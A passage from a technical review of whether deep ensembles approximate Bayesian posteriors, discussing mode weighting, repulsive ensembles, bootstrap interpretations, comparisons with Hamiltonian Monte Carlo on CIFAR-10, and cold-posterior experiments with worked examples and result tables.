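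Suppose the posterior has two modes of equal mass. Networks in one mode give "cat" a probability of about 0.8, networks in the other give it about 0.2, and predictions hardly vary within a mode. The exact average is 0.5. A method that explores only the first mode gives 0.8 whether it takes two samples or a thousand. Two independent draws from the exact posterior come from the same mode half the time, so their average has a root-mean-square error of 0.21. Averaging one network from each mode gives 0.5.

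Wilson and Izmailov expect the posteriors of real networks to have multiple modes, and separately trained networks tend to end in different ones. On a small regression problem, they found that an ensemble of 50 networks approximated a long HMC run more closely than mean-field variational inference did.

The argument explains why the points are well placed, but approximating the integral also requires weights. An ensemble weights each mode by the share of training runs that end there, and posterior mass can be spread far more unevenly than those shares. If two modes have average training losses of 0.100 and 0.101 on 50,000 examples, the likelihood at the better one is higher by a factor of e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. A wide mode can make up for a low peak, because mass depends on volume as well as height.

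A finite ensemble also treats each member as a single point in weight space, with no spread around it. Hoffmann and Elster (2021), in *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*, show that for regression, replacing the posterior with equally weighted point masses at the members gives exactly the usual ensemble formulas. To add spread, they put a Gaussian around each member's last-layer weights after training and choose its variance by maximising the evidence lower bound.

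The correction adds a positive term to the epistemic variance. Suppose the members' forecasts have a variance of 0.01, the added widths contribute 0.04, and the noise in the outcome has variance 1. The total variance rises only from 1.01 to 1.05, but the epistemic part grows fivefold. Leaving out the widths therefore matters little when predicting the next observation, but much more when estimating the underlying curve.

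### Where the training runs end

Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, derive the weights that training runs give to the modes. They treat the members as particles moving through weight space. If the loss has separate minima m₁, m₂ and so on, and gradient descent runs for long enough with tiny steps, the distribution of the members becomes

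Σ Q₀(Θᵢ) δ(w − mᵢ)

Here Θᵢ is the set of starting points from which gradient descent reaches mᵢ, and Q₀(Θᵢ) is the probability that the random initialisation falls in that set.

For example, let a network have one weight, with minima of the loss at −2 and 1 and a local maximum between them at −0.5. If the starting weight comes from a standard Gaussian, each member has a 31% chance of ending at −2 and a 69% chance of ending at 1. Making the minimum at −2 much deeper would move nearly all the posterior mass there, but would not change the 31% as long as the maximum stayed in place. Training more members only tends to bring the share that end at −2 closer to 31%. The theorem does not cover real networks, whose minima form connected sets instead of separate points, but Wild and colleagues note that the dependence on the initialisation remains.

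They trace the problem to a missing term. The evidence lower bound with its sign reversed is

E_Q[−log p(D|w)] + KL(Q ‖ prior)

If Q can be any distribution over the weights, the posterior is the only minimiser of the variational objective. Without the KL term, gradient descent on Q amounts to training each member separately, which is what a deep ensemble does. Weight decay restores the part of the KL term that favours weights that are probable under the prior, but not the entropy part, which favours a more spread-out Q. Wild and colleagues conclude that plain ensembles are not Bayesian in any commonly accepted sense.

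### Restoring the spread

Adding noise during training can supply the missing entropy. In the deep Langevin ensemble of Wild and colleagues, each member follows the gradient with Langevin noise added at every step, and the ensemble uses only the member's final position. As training time goes to infinity, the distribution of that position approaches the posterior, wherever the member started.

D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, use a force between the members instead. Let ρ be the density of the members in weight space. The KL divergence from ρ to the posterior falls fastest when each member moves in the direction

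∇log p(w|D) − ∇log ρ(w)

The first term pulls members towards good fits, as ordinary training does. The second pushes them out of crowded regions. Once ρ equals the posterior, the two cancel everywhere and the members stop moving. Since nobody knows ρ, D'Angelo and Fortuin estimate it from the members' positions with a kernel k(w, w′) = exp(−‖w − w′‖²/h), which is near 1 for close neighbours and near 0 for distant ones. Member i then takes the step

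wᵢ ← wᵢ + ε [∇log p(wᵢ|D) − Σⱼ ∇k(wᵢ, wⱼ) / Σⱼ k(wᵢ, wⱼ)]

where the gradients are with respect to wᵢ.

The guarantee needs infinitely many members and a kernel that narrows as their number grows. Two members approximate the posterior poorly. If the posterior of a single weight is a standard Gaussian, two ordinary ensemble members both end at 0. With repulsion and a kernel bandwidth of h = 1, they settle at about −0.52 and 0.52, which gives a variance of 0.27 instead of 1. With h = 2 or more, the repulsion is too weak to separate them. Estimating a density from ten points in a space with millions of dimensions is much harder.

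Pushing weights apart may also achieve nothing, because two networks can have distant weights and compute the same function. D'Angelo and Fortuin therefore built a second version that pushes apart the members' outputs on a batch of training inputs. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) notes that other methods apply the repulsive force to hidden features or to the gradients of the output with respect to the input.

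Wild and colleagues also combined repulsion with noise, and proved that the ensemble members converge to a unique distribution as their number and the training time go to infinity. Their repulsion comes from an extra penalty in the objective, so the limiting distribution is not the Bayesian posterior, and it has no known formula.

### How the corrected ensembles perform

On a one-dimensional regression problem with two clusters of training points, D'Angelo and Fortuin found that plain ensembles and ensembles with repulsion between members' weights were overconfident between the clusters. Repulsion between members' outputs gave predictions very close to those of HMC. In Wilson and Izmailov's regression experiment, however, the plain ensemble had roughly the right uncertainty between clusters.

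The table gives D'Angelo and Fortuin's mixed results on images for the kernel method described above. Each out-of-distribution score is the probability that a random image from another dataset gets a higher uncertainty than a random test image, so 0.5 is chance level. The other dataset was handwritten digits for FashionMNIST (clothing images) and street numbers for CIFAR-10 (photographs).

| Training data | Ensemble | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Out-of-distribution score, total entropy | Out-of-distribution score, disagreement |
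|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | Plain | 91.1% | 0.129 | 0.958 | 0.975 |
| FashionMNIST | Repulsion between weights | 91.2% | 0.128 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| FashionMNIST | Repulsion between outputs | 91.3% | 0.125 | 0.971 | 0.980 |
| CIFAR-10 | Plain | 85.6% | 0.277 | 0.843 | 0.736 |
| CIFAR-10 | Repulsion between weights | 85.9% | 0.276 | 0.838 | 0.735 |
| CIFAR-10 | Repulsion between outputs | 84.9% | 0.282 | 0.791 | 0.758 |

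On CIFAR-10, repulsion between outputs raised the score based on disagreement but lowered accuracy, log-likelihood and the score based on entropy. Repulsion between weights changed very little. These results do not support D'Angelo and Fortuin's claim that all their methods improve on plain ensembles in accuracy and diversity.

Wild and colleagues compared plain, noisy, and noisy repulsive ensembles on eight small regression datasets. The plain ensemble had the best log predictive density on three, the noisy one on three, and the noisy repulsive one on two. They explain this with a toy loss that has 2,000 minima and an ensemble of 20 members. All three methods sent the members to the same minima when given the same starting points, and most members were alone in theirs. Noise moved a member around its minimum but not to another one, and members in different minima were too far apart to repel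 each other.

If this explanation is right, the corrected ensembles have the same weighting problem as the plain one. The proofs guarantee the right share of members in each mode only in the limit of infinite training time. Over any realistic training time, the initialisation determines the shares, and the corrections change only the spread within a mode. In their review of this literature, McAfee and Barnes likewise suggest that the number of modes may explain why methods with convergence guarantees do not beat plain ensembles.

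### A prior learned from the data

In *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025), Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang argue that a deep ensemble averages exactly over a posterior whose prior is chosen using the training data, as in empirical Bayes, rather than fixed in advance. The chosen prior is the one that gives the training data the highest probability p(D), with no restriction on its shape.

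The proof is short. Suppose a prior π puts all its mass on weight settings that give the training data the same likelihood c. Then p(D), the prior-weighted average of the likelihood, is also c, and Bayes' rule gives

π(w|D) = π(w) c / c = π(w)

A deep ensemble can be an exact Bayesian model average if the prior is chosen to maximise the marginal likelihood, p(D). Because p(D) is the likelihood averaged over the prior, it is highest when all the prior mass lies on weight settings with the maximum likelihood. Any such prior is optimal, however it divides its mass among them, and the posterior equals the prior because the likelihood is the same at all of these settings. If every ensemble member reaches the maximum, then a prior with equal mass on each member is optimal, and the ensemble's average is the exact Bayesian model average under that prior.

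Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues see no contradiction between their result and that of Wild and colleagues, who keep the prior fixed. Both analyses arrive at the same objective. If the prior is allowed to match any Q, the KL term is always zero, and only the plain ensemble's objective remains.

The result depends on every member having the same likelihood. In the toy example with settings A and B, equal prior probabilities became posterior probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4, so the posterior differs from an equally weighted ensemble of A and B. Real members differ slightly in training loss, which on a large dataset is enough to produce the factor of e⁵⁰ calculated above. Weight decay and early stopping also keep members away from the maximum likelihood.

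Such a prior may not express ignorance. If a coin lands heads three times in three tosses, the prior that makes this result most probable puts all its mass on a coin that always lands heads. It gives the data probability 1, compared with 1/4 under a uniform prior over the coin's bias. The posterior is identical to this prior, so the forecast for the next toss is certain heads with no epistemic uncertainty, even though every step follows Bayes' rule. With the uniform prior, the forecast probability of heads is 4/5.

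An ensemble of networks avoids this certainty only because many weight settings fit the data equally well and training from different seeds happens to reach different ones. Five copies of one network would also be an optimal prior, and their average would be just as exact a Bayesian average. The theory therefore gives no reason to prefer five different networks, although users read the differences between them as uncertainty. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues concede that these priors may be too strong and that they trivialise Bayesian inference, because updating on the data leaves them unchanged. For later work, they suggest choosing the most diverse of the optimal priors, or restricting the family of priors so that some probability stays on weights that don't maximise the likelihood.

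### Disagreement as a bootstrap

Jain and Bates use no prior in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*. They ask how much a network's predictions would vary if the training data and the seed were different. The paper is also the source of the large-sample formula for mutual information, (1/2n) Σ σ²(y)/p(y).

The formula comes from expanding the entropy of a member's prediction p around the mean prediction p̄:

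H(p) ≈ H(p̄) − Σ (1 + log p̄(y)) (p(y) − p̄(y)) − ½ Σ (p(y) − p̄(y))² / p̄(y)

Averaged over the posterior, the middle term vanishes because p(y) equals p̄(y) on average. Mutual information is H(p̄) minus the average of H(p), so

mutual information ≈ ½ Σ Var(p(y)) / p̄(y)

For two members that give "cat" probabilities of 0.54 and 0.46, this comes to 0.0046 bits, which is almost exact. For members at 0.9 and 0.1, it gives 0.46 bits, while the exact value is 0.53.

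The second step uses the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. Under certain conditions, the posterior approaches a Gaussian centred on the maximum-likelihood weights as the number of training examples n grows. Its covariance is 1/n times the inverse of the Fisher information, which measures how precisely one example determines the weights. Each predicted probability then has a variance of about σ²(y)/n, and substituting this gives the formula.

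The bootstrap estimates the same variance without a posterior. It gives the training examples random weights, fits the model again, and repeats this many times. Classic resampling with replacement leaves out about 37% of the examples each time, so Jain and Bates mainly used a smoother scheme that keeps every example but varies its weight. They prove that the ratio of the mutual information computed from the refitted models to the Bayesian value tends to 1 as the number of training examples grows.

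If a coin lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses, the posterior for its bias under a uniform prior has a standard deviation of 0.048, close to the bootstrap's 0.049. The two methods disagree after three heads in three tosses, because every resampled dataset contains only heads and the bootstrap standard deviation is zero.

For neural networks, the refitted model depends on the seed as well as on the reweighted data. Jain and Bates therefore split the bootstrap estimate exactly into two parts. The seed part is the mutual information among networks that share a reweighted dataset but have different seeds, averaged over the datasets. The resampling part is the disagreement between datasets after averaging over the seeds within each. A deep ensemble measures the counterpart of the seed part on the original data, but not the resampling part, because its members all train on the same examples.

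They measured both parts on four classification tasks. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 photographs in ten classes. ImageNet has 1.28 million, which they shrank to 32 by 32 pixels. ISIC has 900 images of skin lesions, for which they trained a small network on features from a pretrained one. AG News has 120,000 news articles in four categories, for which they fine-tuned a small language model. For ImageNet, they trained an ensemble of 10 networks on the original data and another on each of 10 reweighted versions. For the other datasets, they used 25 networks per ensemble and 25 reweighted versions. Each ratio to the seed part is the slope of a straight line fitted across the test inputs. The percentages in the table are the ensemble's slope divided by one plus the resampling slope, which is a rough measure of how much of the whole bootstrap estimate an ensemble recovers.

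| Dataset | Resampling part ÷ seed part | Deep ensemble ÷ seed part | Share of whole estimate recovered | Rank correlation of deep ensemble and seed part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 88% | 0.94 |
| ImageNet | 0.30 | 0.92 | 71% | 0.94 |
| AG News | 0.37 | 0.88 | 64% | 0.97 |
| ISIC | 0.66 | 0.84 | 51% | 0.95 |

The part due to the random seed was larger on every dataset, and deep ensembles captured most of it. They fell furthest short of the full bootstrap estimate on the small medical dataset.

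Two further checks did not change the ordering. With classic resampling, the ratio of the resampling part to the seed part rose to 0.24 on CIFAR-10 and 0.47 on AG News, and fell slightly on ISIC. With only 5% of the CIFAR-10 training data, the ratio was 0.21 and the rank correlation fell to 0.79. The CIFAR-10 networks trained for 15 passes through the data and averaged 83% accuracy, well below what this architecture can reach, so some of the variation between seeds may reflect short training.

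### Why the bootstrap theorem fits networks poorly

The theorem connects the bootstrap to the Bayesian quantity only if the weights are identifiable, meaning that different weights give different functions. Neural networks violate this, because reordering or splitting hidden units changes the weights but not the function. The Fisher information is zero in directions of weight space that do not affect the function, so the inverse that the formula requires does not exist. The large-sample argument also assumes far more data points than weights, but the network for the 900 skin images had over a million weights.

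The other doubtful assumption is that some weight setting reproduces the true probabilities exactly. If none does, the posterior and the bootstrap can differ however large the dataset is. Suppose a model estimates the mean of some measurements and assumes their noise variance is 1 when it is 4. After 100 measurements, the posterior standard deviation of the mean is 0.1, because it is calculated from the assumed variance. The bootstrap gives 0.2, because it reflects the measurements' actual scatter. Jain and Bates acknowledge that both assumptions are tenuous for deep networks.

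Jain and Bates's experiments also conflict with the proof's assumption that the average gradient of the loss vanishes at only one weight setting. If that held, every well-trained network would reach nearly the same weights whatever its seed, and the seed part would be negligible next to the resampling part. They found the reverse on all four datasets. The theorem therefore applies when deep ensembles would have almost no disagreement, and it cannot establish that the disagreement they do have is the Bayesian mutual information.

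The seed part may still be useful, but it means something different from the resampling part. Jain and Bates advise practitioners who want less uncertain predictions to consider a larger ensemble before collecting more data. A larger ensemble reduces the effect of the seeds on the averaged prediction, but that average still depends on the particular training set. The resampling part measures this dependence, and a deep ensemble leaves it out.

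### Gains that need no posterior

Ensembles also improve predictions for a reason unrelated to any posterior. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label, so lower is better. McAfee and Barnes use the identity that an ensemble's Brier score equals its members' average score minus the variance of their predictions, summed over the classes. If four members give a photograph of a cat probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 for "cat", their average score is 0.42 and the summed variance is 0.24, so the ensemble scores 0.18. The identity holds for any collection of predictions.

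*Agree to Disagree* objects that beating the average member is a weak result, and that the identity does not explain why ensembles often beat their best member. The paper attributes the gains to members differing on individual inputs while their predictions follow the same overall distribution.

Majority voting can reduce error when classifiers make different mistakes. If five classifiers are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 5.8% of the time. Real networks gain less because they tend to fail on the same inputs.

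Hauptvogel and Igel (2024), in *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles*, argue that Bayesian averaging is poorly suited to exploiting this effect. By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the posterior concentrates on one function as data accumulate, leaving no differing errors to cancel. This makes predictions worse when no single network is right. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only available weight settings are A, which always gives heads a probability of 0.9, and B, which always gives 0.1. After 100 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 10, so the posterior favours one setting by about 9¹⁰, or 3.5 billion, to one. The Bayesian forecast is then about 0.9 or 0.1, whereas an equal average of A and B gives the correct 0.5.

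Wilson and Izmailov had anticipated this argument. They wrote that Bayesian averaging assumes one hypothesis is correct, and that a deep ensemble also collapses onto a single hypothesis as data accumulate, because its members all share one architecture. They consider this collapse desirable for neural networks, which are flexible enough for one hypothesis to be nearly right. Hauptvogel and Igel accept that this flexibility weakens their own argument, but they still expect posterior samples to be too similar.

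The theorem of Wild and colleagues casts doubt on the claim that ensembles collapse as the posterior does. A worse mode's posterior mass shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, but the mode keeps its share of ensemble members as long as gradient descent still reaches it. If the modes correspond to different functions, a deep ensemble can stay diverse long after the posterior has concentrated on one mode.

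In experiments on four classification datasets, Hauptvogel and Igel found that elaborate Bayesian ensembles from the literature were no more accurate than plain ones. They improved accuracy by using held-out data to choose the members' weights, minimising a bound on the ensemble's error. The bound takes into account how often pairs of members are wrong on the same example. Training each member on a resampled dataset, which would add the variation that deep ensembles miss, lowered accuracy. Jain and Bates saw a similar drop on ImageNet, where single networks classified 55% of images correctly when trained on the original data and 51% when trained on the reweighted data.

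## Comparisons with long Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs

HMC samples from the exact posterior if it runs for long enough. Researchers with enough computing power can therefore use its predictions as a reference and measure how far those of an ensemble, or another method that needs less computation, are from them. The result depends on which feature of the predictions they compare and on whether the HMC run was long enough.

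### A one-dimensional regression

For the small regression problem mentioned earlier, Wilson and Izmailov used a network with three hidden layers of 10 units each. They generated the true curve by drawing the network's weights at random, and trained on 120 noisy points in separate clusters. As a reference, they combined 200 HMC chains. They compared this with an ensemble of 50 networks and with mean-field variational inference, using the same prior for all three.

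Their measure was the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. If half the reference's predictions at some input are 10 and half are 20, while another method's are half 14 and half 16, both average 15, but each half of the probability has to move by 4, so the distance is 4. The distance therefore depends on differences in spread as well as differences in average.

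Averaged over the inputs, the ensemble's distance from the reference shrank quickly as the number of members increased. The distance for variational inference stayed about the same regardless of the number of samples, because the samples all came from one mode and their predictions were much too similar between the clusters.

The way the HMC chains were run favours the ensemble. Each chain started from a network that gradient descent had trained for 3,000 steps, then ran for only 2,000 steps. If the chains seldom moved between modes in that time, the share of HMC samples in each mode was roughly the share of training runs that ended there. An ensemble weights its modes in the same way, so the comparison could not have detected the weighting error that Wild and colleagues describe.

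### Three chains on CIFAR-10

Izmailov and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a practical image network, a ResNet-20 that they had adapted for HMC. They trained it without data augmentation on 40,960 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, a number that divides evenly among 512 TPU chips. They started three chains from different random weights, discarded the first 50 samples from each and kept the next 240, which gave 720 samples.

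Each sample took about an hour. The 870 samples, including the discarded ones, took about 61 million passes through the training data, while the 50-member ensemble in the comparison took 25,000. Four years later, Jordahn and colleagues still described this as the largest HMC experiment on a Bayesian neural network.

Izmailov and colleagues used two measures of closeness. Agreement is the share of test images for which HMC and the other method give the highest probability to the same class. Total variation compares all the class probabilities:

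TV = (1/n) Σᵢ ½ Σ_y |p̂(y|xᵢ) − p(y|xᵢ)|

Here p̂ is HMC's averaged prediction, p is the other method's, and the outer sum runs over the n test images. If HMC assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three classes and the other method assigns 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the total variation is 0.2, the amount of probability that would have to move between classes to make the predictions match. The two methods still agree because both give the first class the highest probability. With two classes, predictions of 0.51 and 0.49 for "cat" count as a disagreement, although their total variation is only 0.02.

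The table gives both measures for the ordinary test images and for versions corrupted in 16 ways, such as noise and blur, at five strengths. All the methods were trained on uncorrupted images. Cyclical stochastic-gradient HMC repeatedly raises and lowers its step size, and the preconditioned version also rescales the step for each weight.

| Compared with HMC | Agreement, clean | Total variation, clean | Agreement, corrupted | Total variation, corrupted |
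|---|---|---|---|---|
| One HMC chain against the other two | 94.0% | 0.074 | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| Cyclical stochastic-gradient HMC | 92.7% | 0.099 | 80.9% | 0.194 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC | 92.0% | 0.109 | 79.0% | 0.203 |
| SGLD | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.0% | 0.214 |
| Deep ensemble, 50 members | 91.5% | 0.115 | 79.3% | 0.220 |
| Cyclical, preconditioned | 91.0% | 0.111 | 79.7% | 0.205 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.5% | 0.245 |
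| One ordinary network | 85.5% | 0.190 | 72.0% | 0.334 |

The first and last rows are reference points for the other methods. No method can be expected to match HMC much better than one HMC chain matches the others, and a single network is the baseline without averaging. On clean images, the ensemble closes 71% of the gap between these two rows in agreement and 65% in total variation. Mean-field variational inference closes 38% and 47%, and cyclical stochastic-gradient HMC closes 84% and 78%. On corrupted images, the ensemble closes only 52% and 57%. HMC classified the corrupted images less accurately than the ensemble did, so closeness to HMC is not a measure of accuracy there.

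Agreement figures look high partly because the classifiers are accurate. Two classifiers that are each right 89% of the time would agree on about 80% of images even if their errors were unrelated. The ensemble agrees with HMC on 91.5% of images, well above that level, so it shares many of HMC's errors.

Izmailov and colleagues write that the ensemble was closer to HMC than both SGLD and stochastic-gradient HMC in total variation on clean images, but their table gives a distance of 0.115 for the ensemble and 0.110 and 0.109 for the other two. The table does support their claim that the ensemble had higher agreement with HMC than both on corrupted images, though its lead over stochastic-gradient HMC is only 0.3 percentage points. The figures also support their weaker conclusion that the ensemble is about as close to HMC as SGLD is, and closer than mean-field variational inference. This is still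 notable, because SGLD is designed to sample from the posterior and ensemble training is not.

Methods closer to HMC were not better calibrated in this experiment. The ensemble and mean-field variational inference made more confident predictions than HMC and were the best calibrated. The HMC average's confidence was below its accuracy, and SGLD and the preconditioned sampler came closer to reproducing this underconfidence.

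The advantage of covering several modes also appeared in a NeurIPS 2021 competition that scored entries by how closely they matched HMC samples. *Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the competition received hundreds of submissions and that all the winning entries used approximations with several modes. The tasks included image recognition, regression, shifted inputs and medical data. The organisers released the HMC samples and the scoring script on the competition's page, *neurips bdl competition* (2021).

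### Did the chains reach the posterior?

No test can prove that a finite HMC run has converged. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that most of the posterior mass could lie in regions that none of their chains reached. They could, however, check whether the three chains agreed with each other.

Their main check was R̂, a standard statistic. If several chains explore the same distribution, their averages should differ little compared with the variation inside each chain. For three chains of this length,

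R̂ ≈ 1 + (4/3) × (variance between the chains' averages / variance within a chain)

Suppose three chains give average probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5 for "cat" on some image, and the samples within each chain have a standard deviation of 0.2. The variance between the chain averages is 0.03 and the variance within each chain is 0.04, so R̂ is about √((0.04 + 0.03)/0.04) ≈ 1.3. Well-mixed chains would give a value close to 1, so this is a clear sign that the chains have not mixed.

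Izmailov and colleagues used an R-hat limit of 1.1. About 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 met it, as did 98% in a second experiment on classifying film reviews. The limit is fairly lenient because it allows the chains' averages to scatter by 27% of the standard deviation within a chain, whereas averages of 240 independent samples would scatter by 6%. A prediction can therefore pass when each chain is only as informative as about 13 independent samples.

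The weights did worse on the R̂ check. Most passed, but some had very large values, so the chains were sampling from different distributions in weight space. That alone is no reason to reject the reference, because two chains can settle in copies of the same mode that differ only in the order of their hidden units, and so make identical predictions.

Other checks were more encouraging. On a synthetic regression problem, two chains started from different random weights gave almost identical averages and uncertainty bands. Izmailov and colleagues also took three samples from one CIFAR-10 chain, 50 iterations apart, and plotted the posterior density on the plane through them. The samples appeared to lie in isolated modes, although the chain had moved between them. The researchers infer that connected regions of the posterior contain quite different functions, which would explain why one long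 chain did nearly as well as several.

Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, drew a less favourable conclusion from the same released samples. They counted the test images on which all three chains chose the same class, a stricter test than comparing one chain with the average of the other two. The chains agreed on 90% of clean images but on fewer than 60% for some kinds of corruption. The chains' accuracy also differed by up to 8 percentage points on some corruptions, and the second chain was the least accurate on every corruption.

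Some disagreement is inevitable with a finite number of samples, especially on damaged images where two classes may be nearly tied. To estimate how much disagreement to expect, Sharma and colleagues built artificial chains by resampling the first chain with replacement. These agreed on more than 94% of images in every dataset. The researchers concluded that each real chain was missing part of the posterior and that further chains would probably find new regions.

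Resampling with replacement treats the 240 samples as independent, but successive samples of a chain are usually correlated. The 94% is therefore probably too high for a chain that explores the right distribution slowly. This weakens the argument that the chains were stuck in different regions. The runs are still not a reliable reference for predictions on corrupted images, because 240 samples from one chain did not determine those predictions, whether the chains were stuck or slow.

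The error in the reference limits what the fidelity table can show. If we assume, optimistically, that the average of each chain scatters independently around the exact answer, the distance of 0.074 between one chain and the other two implies that the average of all three is off by about 0.035 on clean images. The 0.005 difference between the ensemble and SGLD is far too small to interpret given that error. The ensemble's 0.075 lead over a single network is large enough to trust. Its 0.021 lead over mean-field variational inference is less secure on its own, but the order is the same in all four columns. If all the chains missed the same region, the error would be larger, and comparing them with each other would not reveal it.

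HMC can estimate uncertainty poorly even on small problems. In *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Sheinkman and Wade (2025) fitted networks with one hidden layer to 500 noisy points on the curve sin(10x)x², using HMC and mean-field variational inference. HMC predicted the curve more accurately at every width from 20 to 2,000 units, but its uncertainty intervals were too narrow, more so than those of variational inference. They suggest that a poorly mixing chain may be the cause. With sigmoid units and widths of 1,000 or more, the predictions from variational inference no longer reflected the data and returned to the prior.

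If HMC's intervals miss the true curve, the chain may have missed part of the posterior, or the exact posterior may be too narrow for this curve. In the second case, HMC would have approximated the posterior accurately, and the wider intervals from variational inference would cover the curve better only because of approximation error.

### Does the spread match too?

Agreement and total variation use only the averaged prediction. Suppose four HMC samples give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and four ensemble members all give 0.7. Both averages are 0.7, so agreement is perfect and total variation is zero. But the mutual information is 0.41 bits for HMC and zero for the ensemble, so all of the ensemble's uncertainty would be classified as aleatoric. The entropies of the averages are also equal, so comparing them would not reveal this difference. The CIFAR-10 results are therefore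 evidence about total uncertainty, but they do not show whether disagreement among ensemble members resembles disagreement among posterior samples.

Izmailov and colleagues plotted the spread of the HMC predictions for eight test images, using 100 samples from one chain. On some images, every sample gave the true class a probability near 1. On others, that probability ranged from nearly 0 to nearly 1 across samples. Individual samples often gave a wrong class high probability, although their average prediction was accurate and less confident.

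Their results also suggest indirectly that HMC samples disagree more than ensemble members do, which would mean that a deep ensemble understates the posterior's disagreement even when its average is close. They report that single HMC samples classify worse than ordinary trained networks, but that the average over the samples is more accurate than the ensemble. An average's Brier score equals its members' mean score minus their variance, so worse members can produce a better average only if they disagree more. In an invented example, if single HMC samples scored 0.40 and ensemble members 0.30, and the averages scored 0.16 and 0.18, the variances would be 0.24 and 0.12. This argument assumes that Brier scores rank the methods in the same order as accuracy does.

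The earlier paper *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference* (2019) found the same pattern for predictive variance when it compared approximate methods, including deep ensembles, dropout and SGLD, with HMC on small problems. In one test, every method except stochastic-gradient HMC had a lower predictive variance than HMC, but those methods' log predictive densities were similar to HMC's or higher. The prior in that test overestimated the variation in the data, so predictions narrower than the posterior's suited the data at least as well. A good log predictive density is therefore poor evidence that a method has the posterior's spread.

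A deep ensemble leaves out the posterior's width around each member, and two studies suggest that this matters. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), each sampling chain starts from a trained ensemble member. With networks of nine hidden layers, the samples had a higher log predictive density than the ensemble on each of four small regression datasets, by 0.27 per example on bicycle rentals and by 1.31 on the energy data. Because the chains began at trained members, the gain came from exploring beyond them.

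Balabanov and colleagues used Monte Carlo dropout in every ensemble member, which adds random variation around each member with less computation. Their comparison used the network and HMC results of Izmailov and colleagues. On several measures, including agreement and predictive entropy, the dropout ensembles were closer to HMC than plain ensembles and several stochastic-gradient samplers were. These measures again concern the averaged prediction, so the results show that the variation around each member brings the average closer to HMC.

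To view the spread directly, Balabanov and colleagues used three two-class problems with two input features and a network with two hidden layers of 10 units. Their reference was four HMC chains of 2,000 samples each, which took little enough compute that they could map HMC's mutual information over the whole input plane. On these problems, a variant in which each unit's incoming weights switch at random between two trained versions matched HMC's predictions best. On photographs, ordinary dropout did best, so the best form of random variation seems to depend on the problem.

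A matching spread of predictions would still be weak evidence that a method has found the posterior over the weights. Sharma and colleagues fitted a network with two hidden layers of 50 units to about 50 points in two clusters. They ran HMC once over all the weights and once over only the first hidden layer. In the second run, they fixed the other layers at their trained values and used a wider prior on the sampled weights. Both runs showed the expected uncertainty between the clusters, although the second sampled under 4% of the parameters and trained about seven times faster. The second run targeted a different distribution from the full posterior, but this is hard to see in a plot of its predictions.

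## Experiments on whether a closer approximation predicts better

If the prior and the likelihood are right, no method that uses only the training data has a higher expected log predictive density than the exact Bayesian model average. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) tested this in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* by drawing artificial labels from the model's own prior and sampling from the posterior at several temperatures. HMC and a stochastic-gradient sampler both predicted best at T = 1, the exact posterior. Real photographs and film reviews are not generated by a network drawn from the prior, so on real data a method can come closer to the posterior and predict worse.

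### Cold posteriors

Wenzel and colleagues found that cooling the posterior raised accuracy and log predictive density on both of their real tasks. They trained a 20-layer image network, ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10, and a text network on IMDB, a collection of film reviews with positive or negative labels. At T = 1, with no cooling, the averaged predictions were worse than those of one ordinary network. On CIFAR-10 the gain from cooling was clear below T = 0.1, and the average still beat the single network at T = 0.0001. On IMDB the best temperatures lay between about 0.01 and 0.2.

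Lowering the temperature to 0.1 amounts to counting every training example ten times and narrowing the prior. If a coin lands heads 7 times in 10 tosses, the posterior under a uniform prior has mean 0.67 and standard deviation 0.13. At T = 0.1 the mean is 0.70 and the standard deviation 0.045, the same as for 70 heads in 100 tosses. It is odd that lowering the temperature should help, since it treats the data as ten times more plentiful than they are.

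Researchers had been using temperatures below 1 for years. Wenzel and colleagues list four earlier sampling papers with temperatures from 0.2 down to below 0.001, one of which used a low temperature because of a programming mistake. Papers on variational inference had reduced the weight of the KL term in the evidence lower bound, in one case to a thousandth of its proper value or less. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian neural network that performed well at T = 1. Their checks on the sampler suggested that it simulated the posterior accurately, which left the prior and the likelihood as possible causes of the poor predictions. They asked why anyone should want better approximations to a posterior that predicts badly.

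Izmailov and colleagues got the opposite result with HMC. At T = 1 and without data augmentation, HMC classified 89.6% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 88.5% for an ensemble of 50 networks and 83.4% for one network. On the film reviews they tried six temperatures from 0.03 to 10, and T = 1 gave the best accuracy and the best log predictive density. The prior seemed to matter little. HMC beat the single network at every prior variance they tried, and two differently shaped priors did about as well as the Gaussian.

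They then ran Wenzel and colleagues' code on CIFAR-10 with and without augmentation. They also replaced batch normalisation with a version that normalises each example separately.

| Augmentation | Normalisation | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | Log predictive density, T = 1 | Log predictive density, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Batch | 87.5% | 91.1% | −0.376 | −0.282 |
| Yes | Separate | 85.5% | 89.6% | −0.434 | −0.317 |
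| No | Batch | 86.9% | 85.2% | −0.401 | −0.479 |
| No | Separate | 84.3% | 80.8% | −0.471 | −0.574 |

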